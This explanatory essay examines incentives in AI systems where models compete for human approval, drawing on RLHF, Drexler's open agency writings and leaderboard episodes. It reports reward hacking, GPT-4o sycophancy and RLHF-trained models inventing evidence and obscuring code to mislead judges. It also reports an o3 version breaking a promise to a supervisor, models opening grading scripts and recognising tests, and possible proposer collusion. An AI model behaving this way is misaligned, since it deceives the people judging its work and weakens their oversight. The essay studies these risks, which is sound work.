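# Incentives created when AI proposers compete for human approval

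## How propose-and-choose AI systems work and what they reward

In a propose-and-choose system, several AI models each propose a plan or an answer, and a person or another model picks one. Small versions of this are already common. Someone asks a chatbot for three itineraries and books the second, or a programmer has an assistant write a function several ways and keeps the version that looks cleanest. Some researchers want to use these systems for much bigger jobs, such as developing a drug or building a factory, partly because people still make the decision. The systems also make the models compete to be chosen.

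The proposer is the model, person or firm that puts forward a plan, answer or bid and gains when it wins. The judge, who can also be a person or a model, chooses among the proposals or rules on a single one. People have long competed this way, as builders bidding for contracts or candidates running for office. More recently, developers have been able to train a proposer directly on the judge's past choices, millions of times over.

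### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, a short essay from February 2023, Eric Drexler proposes this arrangement as a way to use very capable AI safely. Much of the older writing on AI risk pictures one powerful agent that has its own goals, plans internally and acts on its plans. Drexler splits that agent's work into separate jobs. People supply the goal as a prompt, and generative models, like those behind chatbots and image generators, use it to produce a range of plans. Other models assess the plans and report flaws. Someone then picks a plan, and specialised systems carry it out in small steps, each with its own budget and schedule, while further systems monitor the work so that people can revise the plan. A follow-up from March 2023, *Role Architectures Applying LLMs to Consequential Tasks*, explicitly gives the choice to humans, with AI helping to evaluate and explain.

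The 2023 essay discusses diversity more than competition. In Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, proposers compete to write the best plans and critiques, and advisers compete to spot problems for the humans who decide. His later overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this arrangement to an ordinary large organisation, where planners draft options, managers choose, and operating units do the work within a budget.

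Drexler describes roles, and a single large model could fill all of them under different prompts. Three "rival" proposers might therefore be the same model prompted three times, which could limit how many of one another's errors they catch.

Suppose a district health office has $6 million to open a clinic for a town of 20,000 people. An official writes a request with the budget, the expected number of patients and an opening date eighteen months away. Three AI models each return a sixty-page plan. Model A proposes a new building on the edge of town for $5.8 million. Model B proposes converting an empty supermarket for $4.2 million and opening in ten months. Model C proposes prefabricated units beside the bus station for $5.1 million.

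Critic models review all three plans. They report that the site in plan A is two miles from the nearest bus stop, that plan B depends on the supermarket roof being strong enough to carry heavy ventilation equipment but includes no survey of the roof, and that the units in plan C will need replacing after fifteen years. The official reads the summaries, asks some questions, looks at parts of the plans and picks B.

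The first step is a three-week roof survey for a fixed fee, before any construction starts. If the roof is too weak, the office has lost three weeks and the fee, and it can go back to plans A and C. This is a strength of the design, because the office learns something about plan B before spending much on it. A roof is easy to check, but the office won't learn for two or three years whether nurses want to work there or whether the running costs match the forecast.

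### Approval and quality

The official has approved plan B. Approval here means the judge's choice or rating, made before anyone knows the results. Quality means how well a plan would work if carried out or, for a question with a right answer, whether the answer is correct. Nobody knows plan B's quality when the official chooses it. The office won't build A or C, so nobody may ever know their quality, and the official may never find out whether she chose badly.

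Approval and quality often go together. A plan with a better site and a sounder budget is more likely to win, and to that extent competition produces better clinics. But approval and quality can differ because of timing, as described above, and because the judge has less information than the proposer. Model B produced the cost table and all the assumptions behind it, while the official saw only a total and a summary.

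A reader commenting on Drexler's essay noted that picking one item out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about what the judge wants. A choice among three plans conveys at most about 1.6 bits. Even a judge who could read four billion proposals would convey only about 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a serious proposal contains thousands of bytes. The written request and the official's questions convey a good deal more, but most of what is in plan B is still there because the model put it there and the official didn't object.

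A 2019 *Book Review* of Drexler's earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, raises a related worry. AI services may be naturally better at meeting objective targets, such as the number of clicks on a website, than vague ones, such as giving the site's users something of real value. Approval is like clicks in that anyone can record it immediately, while the value of a clinic to a town is slow to appear and hard to measure.

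### Training on human ratings

The reader who counted bits suggested repeatedly showing the judge two plans and asking which is better, instead of having the judge choose once among a huge number of plans. Developers already train chatbots with a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces RLHF to Christiano and colleagues, who trained Atari-playing programs and robots on human comparisons in 2017, and to Ouyang and colleagues, who applied it to large language models in 2022.

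Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it does more of what earns a reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good clinic, so developers rely on people's preferences instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this process into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and using the reward model to train the language model.

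The rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they hand out scores, and they want to limit the number of comparisons because human time is expensive. So, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. It gives every answer a score r, and the usual formula, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) also uses, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

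P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the rater prefers answer A. If A's score is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. After that, the reward model can stand in for the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version.

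Here the language model is the proposer and the rater is the judge, though the reward model is used in place of the rater most of the time. The reward is the rater's predicted approval. In this basic version, nobody follows the advice and reports back on how it went.

The penalty on drift exists because the reward model imitates the raters imperfectly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured, without doing the task better. Suppose raters tended to prefer clinic plans with detailed cost tables because, in the examples they saw, a detailed table usually came with careful work. The reward model learns this pattern and gives long tables a high score. The language model then starts producing long tables full of invented figures, and its score rises even though the plans are no better.

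*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cheap way to study the problem, developed by Gao and colleagues. A large reward model stands in for the human raters, and a smaller one learns to imitate it. Researchers then train a language model to score well on the smaller one and compare the two reward models' scores during training. Both scores rise at first, but past some point the small model's score can keep rising while the large model's score falls. Researchers call this over-optimization.

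A more accurate reward model would help with this, but only up to a point. If long cost tables impress the official herself and she has no time to check the figures, a reward model that perfectly imitates her judgment will reward invented figures too.

### Two expectations about competing proposers

Some people expect proposers in systems like this to learn to please the judge. Drexler is generally optimistic about the design, but much of the support for this expectation comes from his own writing. *Role Architectures* concedes that people will keep and spread the systems whose results appeal to them, which creates an incentive to please even where no model has intentions of its own. One footnote compares AI systems to domesticated species and points out that these include tobacco as well as corn. Another warns that RLHF could give models strong and possibly perverse preferences. In *The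 Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, this has become his primary concern. He worries less about rogue machines fighting to survive than about systems getting steadily better at "pleasing humans" at a cost to human judgment, and he cites social media feeds tuned for engagement as an example of the harm. A comment under the 2023 essay applies the concern to plans, arguing that even if every component is mostly well behaved, there is "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget."

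Others expect rivals to keep one another honest. If plan B leaves out the roof, the other proposers, and any critic whose job is to find faults, have a reason to point it out. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that a single critic can be enough to foil a deception. In response to the objection that very capable systems would collude against their human users, it argues that collusion is easier among a few similar actors that communicate freely and meet repeatedly, and that designers can instead use many different models with opposed roles and few channels between them. Debate, in which opposing models argue before a judge, rests on a similar hope. Another commenter adds that models risk being punished for lying, because every false answer stays in a log, people will stop using a model once they catch it lying, and each model answers alongside ten or twenty others that might expose it.

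The log seems to deter plain falsehoods most when someone can check them soon. It's a weaker deterrent against a plan that relies on a doubtful staffing forecast three years out, and weaker still against one that contains no false statement but spends forty pages on the good parts. The argument about collusion also has a gap, because three proposers can leave out the same awkward fact without colluding. If developers trained all three on the ratings of similar people, and those people tended to mark down plans that dwelt on staffing problems, each model could separately have learned to pass over those problems. A critic rewarded for finding omissions would help. But the critics in Drexler's 2025 version also compete, and it matters a lot whether they win by being right about a flaw or by sounding right to the official.

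Drexler also expects little trouble because AI proposers differ from human ones. A human architect who loses a commission loses income, and will pitch harder next time. A generative model responds to a prompt, and in routine use people discard most of what it produces, which Drexler treats as normal for such models. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds that designers can apply the same fixed model to one problem after another, so that each choice is independent and the model retains no memory of earlier rejections.

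This is a good answer to the worry that a proposer has a personal stake in being chosen. It is a weaker answer to selection pressure, which comes from keeping some outputs and discarding others and needs no motive in the model, or to learned incentives, which appear once developers train a proposer on past choices. Drexler allows for such training in a footnote to the 2023 essay, which suggests RLHF as a way to fit models to their roles. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists reward hacking among the real risks that remain and classes it as a problem for engineering and governance.

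According to another footnote to the 2023 essay, "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection." This rule is sensible, because the official shouldn't approve a plan she can't follow, and the systems that carry it out need clear instructions anyway. But it also means that she judges plans partly on their explanations. If plan C is the best of the three but is badly explained, and plan B is clearly explained, B wins. A comment under *Role Architectures* proposes a stricter standard, which is to favour clear explanations "that stand up under scrutiny". How well that works depends heavily on how much scrutiny the official and the critics can manage.

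### How competition could distort a proposal

A proposer under pressure to win approval could work on persuasion instead of engineering, tailoring the text to the official's known tastes and worries without improving the plan. It could frame a plan favourably, for instance by comparing the cost of the supermarket conversion only with the most expensive alternative. It could hide a drawback, such as the untested roof, by omitting it or mentioning it once on page 47. It could underestimate the cost, quoting $4.2 million for work that will probably cost $6 million, because the official would discover the overrun only after choosing. It could sound overconfident, promising an opening in ten months when an honest forecast would be ten to twenty. It could also attack its rivals, which helps the official if the flaw in plan A is real but misleads her if the proposer has exaggerated or invented it.

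## Choosing among proposals compared with training on the choices

Suppose the health office asks for ten clinic plans instead of three, and the official picks her favourite. This is selection pressure alone, because the models that wrote the plans haven't changed. If a developer then trains the models on her choice and thousands of others, the models acquire a learned incentive, and their next ten plans will be different. People often confuse these two situations when they say that competition teaches proposers to please.

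### The best of ten

In a simple model, each plan has a quality score Q and a presentation score P, which covers everything else that sways the official, such as the tone of the summary or what it leaves out. Her approval is the sum, A = Q + P. Q and P are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variances of independent quantities add, so A has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's approval averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Q and P have the same distribution and contribute to A in the same way, so for any given A, the expected value of each is A/2. The winner's quality therefore averages about 1.09.

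Selection has helped here, because a plan picked at random would have an average quality of 0. Even a judge who could see quality perfectly would average only 1.54. But the winner's approval is, on average, twice its quality. If the official asks for 100 plans, the winner's approval averages 3.55 and its quality 1.77, so she gets a better clinic but overestimates it by more.

The result depends on how much presentation varies. If its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the quality of the top-rated plan out of ten falls to 0.69. The result also assumes that quality and presentation are independent, which is optimistic because the plans with the most serious flaws to hide may be the most polished. Selection does worse than a random pick if the covariance of Q and P is below minus the variance of Q. When presentation has a standard deviation of 2, this happens if the correlation is below −0.5.

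The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of disappointment the optimizer's curse in 2006. It doesn't require dishonesty. P averages zero in the example, so the official's impression of a randomly chosen plan is right on average. The error comes from looking only at the plan that impressed her most. The same effect can produce cost overruns in public contracts even when every bidder estimates honestly.

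Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards the average before comparing them, and shrinking the less reliable ones more. With ten equally reliable impressions, the official would halve them all and pick the same plan, but expect less from it. When reliability differs, shrinking can change the winner. Suppose plan A scores 2.0 but comes from a source whose presentation has a standard deviation of 2, while plan B scores 1.5 and comes from an ordinary source. A's expected quality is a fifth of its score, or 0.4, and B's is half of its score, or 0.75, so the official would pick B.

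### When the proposer adapts

People choosing among proposals can only pick from what the models already write. An economic model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 helps explain what changes when a proposer adapts. It describes employees whose jobs have several parts, some of which the employer can't measure well.

Here is a simple version. A proposer puts effort q into quality and effort p into presentation. Each unit of q raises approval by a, and each unit of p raises it by b. The effort has a cost:

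cost = ½cq² + ½kp² + sqp

The numbers c and k determine how quickly each kind of effort gets expensive, and s determines how much the two compete for the same time and attention. The proposer maximises aq + bp minus the cost. At the best split, a little more of either effort would add exactly as much cost as approval, so a = cq + sp and b = kp + sq. Solving these gives:

q = (ak − bs) / (ck − s²)

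p = (bc − as) / (ck − s²)

These solutions hold as long as ck is greater than s² and neither is negative. If s is zero, they reduce to q = a/c and p = b/k. Each effort then depends only on its own weight and cost, so if the official is easier to charm, the effort spent on charm rises and the effort spent on engineering stays the same.

Shared effort changes this. Suppose quality is twice as hard to produce as presentation (c = 2, k = 1), the official gives them equal weight (a = b = 1), and s = 0.5. The proposer chooses q = 0.29 and p = 0.86. If the weight on presentation doubles, p rises to 2 and q falls to 0, even though the official cares about quality as much as before. If instead she becomes twice as responsive to quality, perhaps because a critic helps her check the engineering, q rises to 0.86 and p falls to 0.57.

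Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward performance on that part. In a propose-and-choose system, this supports Drexler's idea of applying one fixed model to problem after problem. The drawback is that a fixed model doesn't learn from the official's good choices.

For a language model, "cost" has to mean how hard it is for training to bring about a change, since a model doesn't get tired. Training can produce a longer cost table more easily than a better understanding of hospital ventilation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives some support for this reading, as it found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

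Training the proposers on the official's choices also undermines her correction for the optimizer's curse. She halved her impressions of the plans on the assumption that the effect of presentation averages zero. Once the proposers have adapted, presentation raises her impressions of all ten plans, so she overrates even the ones she rejects.

### Keeping the winners without training anything

Many organisations will never train a model, but they will keep the prompt that produced the winning plan, or renew the contract with the vendor that supplied it, and drop the others. This changes the set of proposers even though no proposer has changed its behaviour.

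The quality and presentation of a vendor's later plans depend on whether the winning plan's strengths last. If the winning plan's polish was luck, the vendor's next plan will be average. If it reflects the vendor's usual style, every later plan will carry the same 1.09 of extra presentation, along with the 1.09 of extra quality if that lasts too. Repeated selection compounds the effect. Suppose one prompt in ten includes an instruction to sound confident, and the office keeps those prompts 1.5 times as often as the others. After ten rounds they make up about 86% of the collection, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

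*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this kind of selection mathematically. It treats the deployed copies of a model, or successive versions of an agent's configuration, as a lineage that people keep or discard. All the copies face the same situation at once, so having many copies doesn't protect the lineage if they all do something people don't reward that time. Suppose people reward bold plans 70% of the time and cautious plans 30% of the time, and discard whatever they don't reward. A single proposer would win most often by always being bold, but a lineage that is always bold eventually dies out. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is bold in 70% of its copies and cautious in 30%. Selection can therefore preserve a mixture of behaviour that no individual copy would choose if it were trying to win.

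### Pushing against an imperfect reward model

In the bell-curve example, more selection always improves quality at least a little, but experiments with reward models gave worse results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) used the set-up described earlier, in which a large reward model stands in for people and a smaller one imitates it. The paper compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses the small reward model to pick the highest-scoring of n answers.

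They measured how far each method had moved the answers from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The true score rises to a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), then falls, returning to its starting value at about 2.7 times that value of d.

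Best-of-n sampling follows a different formula from reinforcement learning, but it too eventually makes the answers worse. It both improves and over-optimizes the answers at a smaller KL divergence from the original model than reinforcement learning does, and the relationship between the score being optimized and the true score is similar for the two methods. So selecting hard enough from a model's answers with a faulty measure can produce reward hacking without any further training. Selecting that hard is difficult, though. The best of ten answers has a KL divergence of only about 1.4 from the original model, and the best of a thousand about 5.9, while reinforcement learning can keep going for as long as the developer lets it.

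The bell-curve example probably doesn't show the fall because it assumes that the judge's errors are equally large for every kind of plan. A reward model is likely to be most wrong about answers unlike any in its training data, and heavy optimization finds those answers.

Using larger language models, one obvious fix, improved results overall but left over-optimization about the same. Another, penalizing drift, raised the imitated score at any given distance without measurably improving the true score. The 2024 follow-up studied methods that train directly on people's comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit. The same curve fitted those methods when GPT-4's preferences stood in for the true score, and correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimization.

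### Why a trait spreads during training

Those curves track one overall score, but several groups in 2026 have used mathematics from population genetics to track individual behaviours through reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from how often the model shows it before reinforcement learning and how much better it scores than the alternatives. If π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to its scoring advantage times π(1 − π). A behaviour found in half the answers therefore gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them, so a rare behaviour can go almost unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly.

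A trait can also spread without being rewarded. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, the equivalent of reproduction is that answers that score well become more likely. If the plans with sound budgets also happen to skip over staffing, training on the official's choices will produce more plans that skip over staffing, even if she never cared about that. The equation's estimates closely matched what happened in language models the researchers trained.

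In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 3, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask more generally which training pressures make a given trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures separately, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward for its own sake.

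*Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model. A proposer trained only on clinic plans for one official, for example, can do well by always adding a cost table. If developers train it on clinics, drug trials and software for hundreds of different judges, the cost table helps only occasionally, but working out what the current judge likes helps every time. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

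### A habit of winning or a goal of winning

None of this shows that a model rewarded for winning comes to want to win. In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that training favours a pattern inside a model to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The pattern can be as narrow as a tendency to close brackets in code. Similarly, a proposer could pad its cost tables just because padded tables were common among past winners, without representing the official at all.

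This objection seems logically sound. Watching a proposer win won't show whether it has the habit or the goal, because either kind may write the same plan for the same official. Telling them apart requires changing what the model believes about the judge while keeping the task the same.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, follows its grader's preferences. They took four versions of the model from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader that scores the model's code prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If behaviour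 follows the grader's stated preference in both copies, the model is tracking the grader. The documents need to give users the opposite preference because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference might reasonably guess that users share it.

Later versions of the model followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did when these conflicted with the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law on matters of pure style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In a test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned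 the reverse. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

This is good evidence that at least one training run produced something closer to a goal than a habit. However, the grader was a program checking code, and nobody has shown the same for a proposer trained on an official's choices. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The method also worked imperfectly on a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

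*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports running the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo may have had less reinforcement learning than o3, or a less varied kind. Still, the result counts against assuming that any model trained this way will end up pursuing whatever its grader rewards.

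Other observations would help distinguish a proposer with a habit of adding tables from one with a goal of being chosen. If a model learns that the official has already chosen and nobody will score its plan, the habit should continue, but the goal gives it no reason to add tables. If a new judge dislikes tables, a model with the habit will keep producing them until someone retrains it, while a model with the goal should stop as soon as it learns her tastes. A model with the goal also has a reason to look for information about the judge that it doesn't need for the plan. Some versions of o3 did something like this, opening the grading script or searching for the grader in up to a third of runs on some tests.

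A proposer might also have a goal other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that want a high score on the current task from those that want training to reinforce their behaviour and those that want to be deployed. A proposer that wants to be deployed might accept losing today's contract if losing made people more likely to keep using that AI.

These tests get harder to run as models get better at recognising them. When Højmark and colleagues told models in the prompt what the grader and the users preferred, some models took it for a test and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted. GPT-5.5, for example, identified the set-up as a test and wrote code in the users' style. This is why the researchers implanted beliefs through training instead. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly, because the model can act on a belief about the grader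 without writing it down.

Whether a proposer has a habit of leaving roofs out or wants to win matters to the health office, even if both kinds leave the same roof out of their proposals. Once the official starts checking roofs, retraining on her new choices should weaken the habit. A proposer that wants to win will also start surveying roofs, but it may then leave things out of the staffing forecast, which she still can't check.

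## Chatbots rated by people, in training and on public leaderboards

The over-optimization experiments used a large reward model in place of people, so they couldn't show whether training on approval makes a model better at fooling people. Testing this requires human judges and tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They presented it as the first systematic demonstration that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at fooling people even when nobody intends it.

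### More approval for the same answers

One task was reading comprehension. The model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), along with two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. It picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. A judge who could consult the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 judges were experienced readers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors.

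In the other task, the model wrote a short Python program to solve a set problem, and one of ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers checked whether each program was correct using the tests that came with each problem, 34 on average. In both tasks, judges earned more when they were right.

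The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other using a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how the students checked programs. The students mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in each set. This reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

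| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

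Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise comes from more convincing wrong answers. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The judges put in at least as much effort as before. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

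The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, it invented plausible quotations and statistics, or picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. Before training, an argument might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B, which exposed the flaw. The trained model's arguments stayed consistent, and their logical errors were harder to spot.

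The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, named functions. Students who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them, although the model had never seen those tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set and the original model's passed 58%, but only the original model's program failed the student's tests.

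A habit of writing programs that pass easy tests would explain this result, even if the model had no goal of fooling people. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

These results may not generalise far. The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each, and a developer who had all 34 tests would normally use them all, not just the easiest two. Three minutes is very little time for a passage that long. But the first reward for the reading task was based on verdicts from people with no time limit, and the model trained on it still learned to mislead the hurried judges.

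In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeated the training but rewarded true correctness. The models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less than under the original rewards. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have made the models more misleading.

On the reading task, though, the judges didn't find the new model's explanations convincing and often answered that they were unsure. The reward had covered only the choice of answer, so nothing in training improved the argument. Similarly, a proposer trained only on how clinics turn out might give the health official the best of the three plans but explain it so badly that she rejects it.

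### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

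OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the training data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the changes were released together, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-based reward.

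In the review before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later said this was the wrong call.

The A/B test was a small propose-and-choose contest between two versions of the model, and its judges had the same weakness as the users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can tell immediately whether the answer is encouraging, but may need months to learn whether it was good advice. If a model learns to flatter from training on quick reactions, testing it with more quick reactions is unlikely to reveal the problem. The testers were useful because they were judging something other than that immediate appeal. OpenAI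 said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before each launch, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Wen's judges saw one answer at a time. On Chatbot Arena, models compete directly. The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The companies that make the models are also proposers, since they decide which versions to enter and gain from a high rank. Voters can check only what they already know or are willing to look up. The organisers found early on that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

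The site adjusts every model's rating until the ratings predict the votes as well as possible, because counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula used in RLHF reward models. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. Two models can be compared even if they have never been matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

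The ratings measure approval, which depends partly on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) tried to separate out the effect of presentation by adding four features to the rating formula: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Each feature gets its own coefficient, so the formula estimates each model's rating with style held constant.

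Of the four style features, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. When the organisers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers. When they controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

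Style control can correct too much or too little. Longer answers are sometimes better, for instance because they show the reasoning, and the correction then removes credit they deserve. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The correction also covers only the features someone thought to include. When Arena later added emojis and tone, it found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and several models' ranks shifted again.

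Adding a feature for invented evidence would be much harder, because somebody would have to check the facts. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings, including one for accuracy, improved AI evaluators' judgments but didn't significantly improve the crowd's.

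### Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch post, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard, enough for second place. It attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released.

After complaints, the site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with a lot of emojis. The site's operators said in a statement, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that they were changing their rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the old rules hadn't specifically forbidden custom versions. Meta said that it experimented with many versions, and it denied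 a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the standard version then entered the rankings at 32nd. It cautions against reading too much into this, because many scores were nearly equal and some older models ranked above widely used Claude models. Still, style control had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so if presentation explains most of the gap between the two versions, the original four features failed to capture most of its effect. Adjusting for emojis and tone also lowered the experimental version's rank, which fits that explanation, though the two versions may also have differed in substance.

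### Testing many variants and publishing one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this entry was one of several. They examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models and found that some companies were testing several unnamed variants at once, without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

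This is best-of-n selection by a company, so the optimizer's curse applies, and the top score among 27 variants will tend to be partly luck. To show this on the real site, the researchers secretly entered the same small model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

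How much a company gains this way is disputed. The paper's summary of its simulations gives about 100 points for testing ten variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for twenty, and the two figures can't both be right for the same set-up. Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores didn't really differ.

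A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate of how much luck can raise the top score. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The luckiest of 27 copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error falls to about 6, and the luckiest of 50 copies would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. New votes after release also reduce this gain, as the operators pointed out. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

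But fresh votes remove only the luck from a variant's score. If the variant won because voters like its cheerful tone, they will keep liking it and its score will stay high. The operators argued that any lasting gain must come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This argument holds if "best" means most approved, but the operators' own work on style control shows why the most approved model need not be the most accurate or useful.

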